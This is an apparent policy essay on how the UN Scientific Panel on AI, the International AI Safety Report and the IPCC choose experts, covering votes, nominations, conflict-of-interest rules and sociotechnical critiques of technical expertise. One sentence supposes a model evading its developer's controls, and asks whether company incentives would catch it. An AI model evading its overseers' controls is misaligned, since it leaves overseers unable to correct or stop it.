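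At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, the plenary sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting, decisions and the role of experts, and a bureau administers them. The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to do both jobs. They must do so on a panel of 40 people who live far apart, meet mainly online and mostly have little experience of UN procedure.

The members have filled some of the gaps. Bengio told the Assembly that at their April meeting in Madrid they had agreed on how to sign off on the preliminary report. Any member could refuse to approve it and have the refusal stated at the end, but no single member could block publication. Nobody refused. The Panel therefore has a way to record dissent from a report as a whole, which governments had been asking about. Ressa said that members also continually updated their disclosures of interests and strictly limited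 who could attend meetings or see documents. These rules are sensible, but the Panel wrote them for itself, and in June the British delegate was still asking whether it would publish its methodology.

The interactive dialogue, in which the Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, is all that remains of the proposed Plenary on AI. At the first one, countries had three minutes each, and an automatic timer cut off the Algerian and Moroccan delegates. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", including some for developing countries. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because it would quickly become politicised if it did. The resolution supports his answer, but the exchange showed how little governments can do to direct the work now that it has begun, since the Panel can decline the topics they ask for.

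Governments didn't want the UN itself to fill this gap. Oweke says UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, lobby governments to protect their roles, and sometimes give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. He says this is why governments wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical support. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

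The drafts support his claim. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported that the zero draft named that office, the ITU and UNESCO among the bodies that would support the Panel. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that all three names had been removed. The UN General Assembly's final text mentions only "system-wide capacities", including those of a working group of many UN agencies.

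The change made little difference in practice. The digital office now coordinates the secretariat, and Guterres had the applications to join the Panel reviewed by the same three bodies that governments had removed from the draft. The final resolution had no appointment committee and didn't specify who would review applications instead. Because governments could not agree on how much to trust one another to choose the experts, much of the choice went to UN officials whose influence they had tried to limit.

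### The vote and the American objections

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. It would probably have appointed the members the same way if the United States had not asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

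The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, made two kinds of objection, the first to the UN's involvement. According to UNRIC, she called the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting created by the same resolution, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

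This is a weak objection to the Panel, which can't regulate anything. Authoritarian states can nominate candidates, but the United States had as many members on the list as China. The Group of 77's original proposal, which included an elected bureau, would have given authoritarian governments much more influence than the structure the United States voted against.

Her other complaint, that the UN chose the Panel in a "nontransparent way", has more substance, because the UN has not explained in its accounts of the selection how it weighed the criteria. The Group of 77 also demanded transparency. The appointment committee in the first revision might have helped, because governments could have questioned its 20 identifiable members about their decisions. It would not have guaranteed transparency, since committees can also deliberate in secret.

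Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, welcomed Guterres's list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The bloc repeated that selection should be transparent and based on merit while ensuring "regional and academic diversity". Mexico's delegate praised the list's balance of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development. A year earlier, many of these governments had wanted to elect the Panel's leaders. Perhaps they cared more about a fair distribution of seats than about choosing who filled them, or perhaps they saw that rejecting the list would have left them with no panel.

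In the same month, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, although it had backed the previous edition. Thirty countries and international organisations supported the report, including Britain, China and the European Union. Bengio said that the more international agreement there was the better, but the report did not depend on American support.

The example of the United States is a problem for the argument that governments act on findings they helped to commission. The country had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel and withdrew anyway. It also opposed the UN Panel, whose members were chosen through a different process. A larger role in selection would probably not have kept the country involved in either, because it objected to the UN's competence in the whole field. Defenders of state involvement can fairly answer that commenting on a draft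 is a very small part in commissioning it, and that one government's change of policy can't settle the matter for the other 192. Still, these bodies most need the support of the country with the most influence over AI companies, and nobody has yet found a selection procedure that secures it.

### Whether governments would send loyal officials

Critics of state nomination fear that governments will send people who follow instructions. Global Partners Digital argued that a purely state-led process would undermine "inclusive, transparent and balanced governance". The governments' nominees to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel provide mixed evidence on this. According to the UK government's list of July 2025, France and Türkiye chose officials, Canada chose its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, and Chile chose an academic, Raquel Pezoa. Australia had not yet chosen anyone.

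The test is imperfect because these nominees only comment on drafts, which gives a government good reason to send someone who can speak for it. It might choose differently for a panel whose members do the writing. Job titles are also a poor guide to loyalty. A professor at a state university may depend on the government's goodwill as much as a civil servant does, and a chief science adviser may see giving unwelcome advice as part of the job. Other governments can distrust a nominee with any job title. Ukraine, for example, abstained in the Assembly vote because it objected to a member whom Russia had nominated.

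Governments tend to treat panel members from their own countries as theirs, even when those members serve in a personal capacity. In June 2026 the Polish delegate told the co-chairs that Poland was "happy and proud" to have a citizen on the Panel. Brazil's delegate said Teresa Ludermir embodied the broader approach to AI that Brazil had consistently advocated. This suggests that governments can feel ownership without electing anyone, which helps those who want scientists to stay independent. But that feeling may also put pressure on a member whose conclusions embarrass her government.

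Letting governments choose the experts may do more harm through the people they leave out than through the loyalists they bring in. Ressa told the Assembly that she had faced online attacks and then "lawfare", and that her government was no longer trying to jail her. If only governments could nominate Panel members, the Philippines would hardly have nominated her while it was prosecuting her. A scientist whose findings embarrass an AI company that their government backs could also be left out, and no one would notice because the UN would never have received the name.

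Morse and colleagues tried to guard against loyal appointees by excluding anyone who currently worked for a government or earned significant consulting fees from one. Open nominations would also have let critics apply. But at the last stage, the 14 states that could have blocked a report could also have rejected a slate that included a critic they disliked.

The danger therefore depends on whether governments can only add names or can also remove them. When government nomination is just one of several ways to become a candidate, a government can promote someone loyal but can't keep a critic out of the pool. The UN also had plenty of other applicants to choose from. The final resolution mostly works this way. The exception would be a country that screens its own citizens before they apply, as Algeria seems to have done, because applicants who fail the screening may never appear in the UN's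 count.

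## The view that other disciplines and affected people are experts too

Many social scientists, and some engineers, think the usual view of what an expert on AI risk has to know is too narrow. They point out that a model seldom harms anyone by itself. The harm also depends on who uses the model, the organisation that installed it, and what its maker and buyer stand to gain. If that is right, a sociologist who studies hospitals is an expert on the risk itself, and a nurse or a patient may be one too.

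If a model gives wrong medical advice one time in a hundred, whether a mistake hurts anyone depends on whether a doctor checks the advice, whether she has time to, and whether the hospital bought the model to employ fewer doctors. Machine learning research can lower the error rate, but it can't answer those questions. If the error rate falls, doctors may even stop checking, and more patients could be harmed. The argument also applies to more extreme dangers. If a model starts to evade its developer's controls, the company is more likely to notice in time if it rewards staff for delaying a launch when something looks wrong.

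*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) is an early statement of this "sociotechnical" view. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. Their article appeared in *Science* a few months before the Bletchley summit, when Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. This goes further than the common complaint that safety researchers neglect present harms, because it covers potential dangers too.

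A committee that advised the US government reached a similar view after hearing two panels of experts. It recommended that the American AI Safety Institute address broader societal concerns as well as the engineering of models, according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024).

### Crash-test dummies and oximeters

In September 2023 the British government announced that it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, and her colleague Ewa Luger replied in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* with an argument from the history of engineering. They wrote that engineers alone cannot design a safe car, because the work also requires people who know how much force different bodies can bear, how drivers behave and what they can see.

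Vallor and Luger argue that narrow expertise led to seat belts and crash-test dummies modelled on the average man, and so to much higher death rates among women. Their other example is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through the skin. Its designers failed to make sure it was accurate on dark skin, so during the Covid pandemic it routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels. They add that mixed teams of computer scientists, social scientists and others built some of the best tools for finding faults in AI, such as algorithmic audits.

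These cases show that engineers can overlook large groups of people, but they are weaker evidence about who should sit on a scientific panel. The missing knowledge about women's bodies and dark skin was technical, and a specialist in biomechanics or physiology could have supplied it. A panel also reviews other people's studies rather than designing a car, so it can cite a physiologist without including one, as long as some member knows the work exists and can judge its quality. Vallor and Luger also picked out failures by narrow teams without asking how often mixed teams fail.

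Vallor and Luger also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. The Bletchley summit was going to focus on frontier models and leave out "low risk" systems already in use, and they ask to whom those systems are low risk. They also ask which technical expert can judge when a harm is "significant", or whose values an AI system should follow. But sociologists have no more authority on such questions than computer scientists do, so this is a better argument for giving the public a say than for adding academics from other disciplines.

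### Dobbe's critique of the Safety Report

Roel Dobbe applied this kind of criticism to the Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which he published a week after the report's January 2025 edition came out. Dobbe has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science and teaches at Delft University of Technology.

Dobbe's standard is system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt for decades with the hazards of systems that run on software. Its practitioners identify and evaluate hazards, then eliminate or control them through design and management. Nancy Leveson, the pioneer of the field, whose work Dobbe mainly relies on, includes in it managers' interests, operators' psychology, staff licensing and the law's effect on accident investigations. Her central principle is that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and procedures,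 so nobody can establish it by examining one component.

He accepts much of the report's conclusions. He agrees that tests of models often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. He also welcomes a passage on the need for system safety approaches, but regrets that the executive summary omits it.

Dobbe expects technical methods to fail in these ways when people look for safety in the model. He starts with the report's glossary, which defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out the users and the organisation around them, and therefore also remedies such as staff training, working procedures and bans on particular uses.

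The glossary defined safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which Dobbe thinks confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can identify people almost perfectly and still do serious harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for pilots are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A component's safety therefore depends on what surrounds it and can't be judged from its reliability alone.

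He also objects to the description of malfunctions as a cause of "unintended" harm, where "unintended" meant not intended by the user. Once developers know a model malfunctions in a certain way, they can foresee the harm, and Dobbe thinks they and whoever deploys the model should be responsible for preventing it. Otherwise users end up in what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for a machine they barely control.

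Finally, Dobbe objects to generality. The strength of materials limits what an engineer can build, but software has no such limit, so designers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because even their developers can't explain how they work. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, since safety requirements come from a particular use. For many safety-critical jobs, he would prefer simpler models.

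Dobbe is right to separate reliability from safety, and the distinction is a reason to include people who study how organisations use models. His conclusion about general-purpose AI is weaker. Manufacturers sell many parts that have no single purpose, and buyers still need to know how those parts fail. Some dangers also vary little between workplaces. For example, a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous wherever the novice can use it. Dobbe could answer that even this risk depends on a wider system, including the companies that sell laboratory supplies. But if every risk depends on its setting, a panel would need more experts on hospitals, courts, schools, banks and other settings than it could seat.

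The critique also does not show that the Safety Report lacked the right people. The report has a passage on system safety, so at least one of its 96 contributors evidently knew about the subject. Dobbe attributes the field's technical framing to the dominance of computer scientists and software engineers, but in this case the knowledge was available and the people in charge of the text gave it little prominence. Adding a safety engineer to the writing group might change little if the Chair and lead writers had already settled the definitions and scope.

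### A warning system in a hospital

An invented example shows how the kinds of knowledge differ. Suppose a hospital installs a tool that reads patients' records and warns nurses when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 develop it. The tool warns nurses about 16 of those 20 and about 98 of the other 980.

An engineer would notice that the tool missed four cases and that only 16 of its 114 warnings, about one in seven, were correct. She could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the tool would then miss more cases. She would also want to know whether the tool does worse here than in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

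A sociologist of work would watch the nurses. When six warnings out of seven are false, busy people learn to dismiss them. If the nurses dismiss half of the correct ones, the tool helps eight patients instead of 16, although its measured accuracy hasn't changed. She might also find that managers had cancelled a nightly round because they expected the tool to replace it. If the nurses used to catch ten cases on that round, the hospital was safer before it bought the tool. And if managers discipline a nurse whenever a patient dies after a dismissed warning, the nurse takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, as in Elish's crumple zone.

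A patient with dark skin might notice something that the engineer and the sociologist both missed. He is short of breath, but the oximeter on his finger shows a normal reading. The tool relies on that reading, and the staff believe the screen. The engineer may never find the fault in the hospital's records, because the same oximeters produced them. But the patient can't tell from his own case whether the device is inaccurate for everyone with dark skin or has only failed him. Somebody has to find that out by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples from many patients.

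### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

The patient knows something important, but that doesn't settle whether he belongs on a panel. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, draw a helpful distinction. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can discuss that work as its practitioners do but can't do it themselves.

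Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. After nearly a decade he passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers to technical, non-mathematical questions from a physicist's. He and Evans insist that such expertise comes only from long conversation with the people in a field. Reading is not enough, because readers can't tell from a journal article what specialists think of it. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Specialists ignored it, but an outsider could not have learned that from the paper.

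A large part of a scientific panel's work is knowing which papers to take seriously. Collins and Evans also hold that peer review and grant assessment would be impossible without interactional expertise, since reviewers often judge work they couldn't have done.

The distinction between contributory and interactional expertise strongly supports the claim that social scientists belong on panels. A panel that assesses AI's effect on jobs has to cover wages, and a labour economist has contributory expertise on them. She also needs enough interactional expertise in machine learning to follow her colleagues. By the same standard, a machine learning researcher who has never talked at length with economists has no more expertise on wages than a layperson.

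The claim that affected people belong on panels is harder to defend in general, because it depends on what the particular people know. Collins and Evans discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whom government scientists advised after fallout from Chernobyl reached their land. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they had contributory expertise in sheep farming, and the scientists should have learned enough about farming to use it. AIDS activists in the United States, by contrast, learned to discuss treatment with medical researchers.

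Collins and Evans take the opposite view of parents who believed that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) had caused their children's autism. These parents had a large stake and vivid experience, but neither qualified them to judge whether the vaccine was to blame. A nurse who has used the sepsis tool for a year resembles the farmers. The patient is closer to the parents when the question is why the tool failed, although the comparison is a little unfair to him because he was right about the reading.

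Some philosophers and social scientists find this too strict. Plaisance and Kennedy wanted to count anyone who can interact productively with specialists as an interactional expert, so that science would draw on more kinds of knowledge and become more democratic. Collins and Evans replied that such a loose definition would also give anti-vaccine campaigners a claim to expertise. They have a point, because a panel has to turn most people away and needs a definition that rules some people out.

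*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) proposes separating expertise from political rights. In the technical phase of a decision, people with relevant expertise establish what is true. In the political phase, everyone with a stake has a right to be heard about what to do. A scientific assessment that is not allowed to recommend policy falls almost entirely within the technical phase, so being affected by AI is not in itself a reason for a seat on the panel.

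But someone has to choose which risks to assess before the technical work can begin, and that choice is partly political. Vallor and Luger's question about who bears the "low" risks applies here. By Collins and Evans's own reasoning, affected people should have a say in that choice, but they can have it without becoming authors.

A few people can claim expertise from both their profession and their personal experience. Ressa has faced online attacks and, as a journalist, has investigated how such campaigns work, so the case for her seat on the UN Panel rests on both.

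### Risks that appear in the news

Supporters of wider membership often add that people outside the expert community see risks that experts overlook. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked for such risks in news coverage, which they expected to include more voices than an expert's list of risks.

They gathered English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only national outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking site had rated, and were able to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the harmful effects. This produced a list of 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles.

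Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these impacts by hand. They began with a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from eight government and 16 company policies. Many impacts didn't fit, so the two researchers added 16 categories, including over-reliance on AI, mental and emotional harm, use by authoritarian governments, and environmental and existential risks.

Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned risks to legal rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

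The 16 new categories show that governments and companies had left many risks out of their policies, but experts had not necessarily overlooked the same risks. Researchers had written about existential risk for many years, and the January 2025 Safety Report covered both loss of control and environmental damage. Journalists also get many of their stories about AI from experts and companies, so news reports are an imperfect substitute for accounts from the people a system has harmed.

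Outlets in all six regions covered societal risks most and legal risks second most. African outlets gave societal risks the most coverage of any region (55.6%) and existential risks the least, but these are differences of degree. The sample may hide larger regional differences because it left out Latin America, paywalled articles and everything not in English. GPT-4o sorted the remaining impacts into categories with mediocre accuracy, scoring 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Allaham and colleagues compared its choices with their own. They therefore reported figures for only the six broad categories it recognised best.

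### Replies from defenders of a narrower panel

One reply is that safety research is already broader than its critics suggest. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases for mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, checked the references of influential papers, and selected 383 papers from 2,783 candidates. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where models fail because data are mislabelled or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, added that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce risk.

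This is a good answer to people who think AI safety is only about extinction. It doesn't answer Dobbe's complaint that the field is too technical, because most of the eight types are engineering problems. The selection rules also favoured such problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words such as "robust" and excluded papers that covered a single application and had no wider lesson. A study of how nurses in one hospital respond to warnings might well have failed that test. Other rules would have given a different picture, and researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, a question *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves want more kinds of researchers to take part, and they don't use their review to defend technical panels.

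A more serious reply is that a broader panel is slower and less coherent. People from different fields have to learn each other's vocabulary before they can agree on a text, and some evidence suggests they start far apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors with the same label. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics.

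About half of the authors with at least two papers in the sample used keywords from both fields, so the fields are less separate than they appear from those figures. But Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from engineers that ethicists' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system. A panel that includes both groups should expect to spend time on such disagreements.

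A panel can reduce the difficulty of including many disciplines by choosing people who already work across the divide, including some from the technical side. The AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, for example, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which reported that the rival camps want many of the same outcomes. A broad panel can also work quickly, as the UN Panel did on its preliminary report, though critics have faulted the result.

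Defenders of a narrower panel also say that affected people can be consulted without being members. This seems right for most affected people. One patient can't speak for all patients, and few nurses could take on the UN Panel's unpaid workload. Researchers can interview hundreds of patients and publish what they learn, and the panel can weigh those studies like any others.

Consultation achieves more when it happens early. The civil society organisations that commented on the 2026 Safety Report saw a draft only after its Chair and writers had decided what to cover. A nurses' union or a patients' group would have more influence if, before recruiting the writers, the Chair asked it which harms to assess.

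## How the IPCC selects its authors

The IPCC does some of this early consultation at a scoping meeting, where participants draft the report's outline before authors are recruited. The people it invites may come from "relevant stakeholder and user groups" as well as from science. All sides of the dispute over AI cite the IPCC's procedures. People who want governments involved point to the elections, nominations and approval sessions, while those who want scientists left alone point to the chapters, which the authors write themselves. Each group accurately describes a different stage of the work.

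The IPCC's 195 member governments make decisions by consensus in the plenary. Each assessment report has three main volumes, one from each working group. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III how to limit it. Each group has a bureau headed by two co-chairs. Governments elect the bureau members at the start of each assessment cycle, most recently in Nairobi in July 2023.

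### From an outline to a list of names

The IPCC (2013) sets out the steps in Appendix A to its governing principles. The working group's bureau selects participants for the scoping meeting from people nominated by governments, observer organisations and bureau members. The plenary then decides whether to go ahead with the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments agreed the three outlines for the current (seventh) cycle in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025.

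The secretariat next asks observer organisations and national focal points for nominations. Observer organisations are bodies, such as universities and research networks, that the IPCC has admitted to its sessions. A focal point is the office that handles IPCC business for a government. Britain's focal point is in its energy ministry, according to DESNZ's *Contributing to the IPCC*.

Standring reports in *Participant Diversity* that some focal points forward every application for nomination, while others make their own selection first. That selection can become political if officials ask whether a scientist is likely to agree with government policy, although the research Standring cites for this is about the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart.

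A focal point that opposes an expert can't keep them out altogether, because observer organisations can nominate the same person and the bureau may also pick "other experts as appropriate, known through their publications and works". In practice, experts normally seem to be nominated. According to the British guidance, they need a nomination from a focal point, an observer organisation or a bureau member.

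The working group's bureau makes the final choice. According to Standring, the co-chairs do most of the selection work, with help from their technical support unit, a small professional staff. The co-chairs look for people who can cover the topics in the outline, then work with their staff to fill gaps in the chapter teams, often with women and researchers from the Global South. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC selected 721 experts from 2,858 nominations, or about one in four, so a nominee had a far better chance than an applicant to the UN Panel. Individual nominators can have a lower success rate. For the seventh assessment, the IPCC selected five of the 27 people nominated by Future Earth, a research network.

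Each bureau has to report to the plenary on how it chose authors and how far it met the criteria. Standring still finds the process opaque, because outsiders can't tell how much of the result comes from the formal rules and how much from national pre-selection and the habits of each support unit. People have made a similar complaint about how the UN chose its 40 AI experts.

### What the written criteria ask for

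When a bureau puts together the authors of a chapter or report, Appendix A tells it to aim for:

- a range of views and expertise, covering social and economic questions as well as science and technology
- authors from different parts of the world, including at least one (and usually more) from developing countries
- both newcomers and people who have worked on IPCC reports before
- a balance of men and women

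These four aims apply to the group as a whole, so an individual author does not have to be interdisciplinary. The UN Panel's terms are ambiguous on this point. Governments did not rank the aims or set quotas, apart from the minimum for developing countries, so the bureau decides what to do when the aims conflict.

The list also has no definition of an expert. Appendix A does not require a doctorate or a minimum number of publications. The only personal requirements for a lead author are a proven ability to write sound text that fairly represents many other experts' contributions, and the ability to meet deadlines. Whoever controls the report's outline has a large influence on which disciplines are included. If governments approve a chapter on cities, the bureau needs people who know about cities, and an urban planner counts as an expert on climate change for that report.

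The IPCC is unusual in wanting authors with differing views. It relies on their disagreement to keep any one opinion from dominating a chapter. The General Assembly asked for a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes on the UN Panel, but not for people who disagree with one another.

### What each role involves

The bureau selects people for the first three roles in this table. The lead authors can recruit contributing authors themselves, and anyone with relevant expertise may register as a reviewer.

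| Role | Work | Power over the chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating lead author | Runs a chapter and makes sure the team finishes it | Shares the lead authors' control, with overall responsibility for the chapter |
| Lead author | Weighs the literature and drafts part of a chapter | Responsible for the content, subject to governments accepting the report as a whole |
| Review editor, two to four per chapter | Checks that the authors properly consider the comments they receive | Can't rewrite the text, but must ensure that an annex describes any major scientific disagreement that remains |
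| Contributing author | Supplies text, data or graphs | None; lead authors may edit or merge the material |
| Expert reviewer | Comments on drafts | None, but the IPCC later publishes the comments and the authors' responses |
| Government focal point | Nominates experts and sends in the government's comments | None beyond those comments |

The several hundred lead authors therefore have most of the power over the chapters. They must also record in the text any view that is scientifically valid but can't be reconciled with the consensus. Nobody on the Safety Report has this duty, at least under its 2024 rules.

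### Where governments have influence

Governments have most of their influence over authorship before anyone starts writing. They elect the bureaus that choose the authors, nominate many of the candidates, and approve the outline. Some have used their power over the outline to keep subjects out. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on how states approve the IPCC's work, reports that governments have sometimes opposed references to "fossil fuel" in outlines, some because they produced oil and wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

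The authors then work on their own. Independent experts review the first draft, which governments receive only for information. Each government sends a single set of formal comments on the second draft. The lead authors have to take these into account but remain responsible for the text.

Once the final draft is ready, governments *accept* the chapters, which means they agree, without discussing the text line by line, that the volume is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover must state that they have not approved the report in detail. The co-chairs draft the summary for policymakers, and governments *approve* it by agreeing on every line. The summary must stay consistent with the chapters, and the coordinating lead authors advise on whether it does.

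Phrases that diplomats negotiated can also end up in chapters that they have no right to edit. After governments approve a summary, the authors may have to change a chapter to match it, and they must list those changes in writing. Usually these changes should only tidy up the wording, since the summary was supposed to match the chapter to begin with.

*Politics of Approval*, another academic account, finds the struggle over climate change most visible in the approval session, because ministers and negotiators later quote the summary. The bureau elections and the outline matter more for who counts as an expert, because the authors have been at work for years by the time governments argue over a sentence. When UN member states dropped the plenary from the UN Panel, they gave up control of the outline and the leadership as well as the chance to edit. The Safety Report is at the opposite extreme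 from the IPCC, because its Chair holds powers that the IPCC divides between its governments, bureaus and lead authors.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors until 2011, when it adopted one after a dispute over its 2007 Fourth Assessment Report. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had been wrong to say in the report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it had taken from an environmental group's publication. Critics also accused the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of a conflict of interest because he advised banks and other companies with a stake in climate policy. Pachauri denied it and said the fees went to the research institute he ran.

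The IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review its procedures. Hicks and Ward recount in *IPCC report writing process* that the Council published its review in August 2010. The Council recommended, among other things, a strict conflict-of-interest policy for the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff. Governments adopted the policy in May 2011 and added the disclosure form and enforcement rules that November.

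The current conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC (2024) amended in Sofia, distinguishes conflict of interest from bias. A person has a conflict if she could gain directly and materially from what a report concludes. Bias is a strongly held point of view, which does not count as a conflict, and the IPCC addresses it by balancing the team with people who hold other views. A scientist who has campaigned for a carbon tax for 20 years can be a lead author, while one who owns a patent on a carbon-capture process may have to give something up first.

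Candidates declare their interests on a form before they are appointed and update it every year. They list their employers, consulting work, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony, seats on the boards of advocacy groups and anyone who pays their travel costs. Only current interests count, so a former oil company employee whose ties have ended has nothing to declare, but someone with a job application pending at an oil company does. The working group's bureau reviews the authors' forms. If it finds a conflict, the author can usually resolve it by selling the investment or staying out of the relevant discussions.

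The one exception is that the IPCC may keep an author whose conflict of interest can't be resolved if that person makes a "unique contribution" and the conflict won't harm the report. A central committee has to agree, and it must publish the conflict and its reasons. This seems a sensible compromise for any field where companies hold much of the knowledge, because it lets a panel use scarce expertise without hiding where it came from.

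The weaknesses are in enforcement. Apart from those exceptional cases, the forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the cycle ends. The central committee consists of the IPCC's elected leaders and two lawyers from its parent UN agencies, so the leaders largely police one another, although no member may judge their own case. In March 2013 the committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's bureaus and found no conflicts. Some committee members had earlier worried that people were disclosing too little, according to an IPCC document on how the policy was working. The policy also doesn't cover the government delegates who approve the summary, even those from countries that depend on oil exports.

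The policy doesn't bar company employees as such. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) found an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco among the current authors. The bureau may have had good reasons for accepting this person, but outsiders can't check because the forms are confidential.

### The seventh assessment without the US government

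The United States had taken part in the IPCC since its founding, but in February 2025 the Trump administration kept its delegation away from the Hangzhou meeting where the outlines were agreed. NASA stopped Katherine Calvin, its chief scientist and co-chair of Working Group III, from attending and ended funding for a technical support unit.

Just before the call for authors, the US State Department cancelled the process in which the government normally publishes a notice inviting scientists to apply and then nominates some of them. Ten American universities and other institutions that already had IPCC observer status formed an alliance to make nominations instead, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU). On 20 March they opened a website where researchers could put themselves forward (AGU, *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access*, 2025). In April they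 sent the IPCC more than 280 nominations.

The IPCC announced 664 authors that August. By Tandon's count, 55 worked at American institutions, compared with 74 in the sixth assessment. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who helped to coordinate the nominations, told Inside Climate News that the lack of federal support was not the only reason for the drop, and that she didn't mind the drop because it made space for others. The drop was steeper among government scientists. The federal National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) went from eight authors to one, who was listed as about to retire.

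President Trump formally announced the US withdrawal from the IPCC on 7 January 2026, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and open to all UN members, with or without a formal announcement. AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work* (2026) reported that more than 70 American or US-based experts would continue in their roles. Calvin remained a co-chair even though NASA had dismissed her, because the member governments had jointly elected her and her own government had no obvious way to remove her.

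The second route to nomination therefore kept American expertise in the reports after the American government had left, much as its supporters would hope. But AGU and the alliance had to raise money for travel that the government used to pay for, and observer organisations have no vote in the plenary. American scientists can still write chapters, but no American delegate needs to agree to the summary. Scientists can also take part in AI panels without their government's support, as two Americans do on a UN Panel whose appointment their government opposed.

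### The deadlock over dates and money

The governments that stayed have also strained the seventh assessment by failing, at six meetings in a row, to agree when its three volumes should appear. Many want all three in time for the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

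Delay suits countries that would rather not face new findings during the stocktake, but there is also a respectable argument for it. Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that a 2028 deadline would give IPCC authors less than three years, and describes the alternative as working at a "reasonable pace" without politicising the science.

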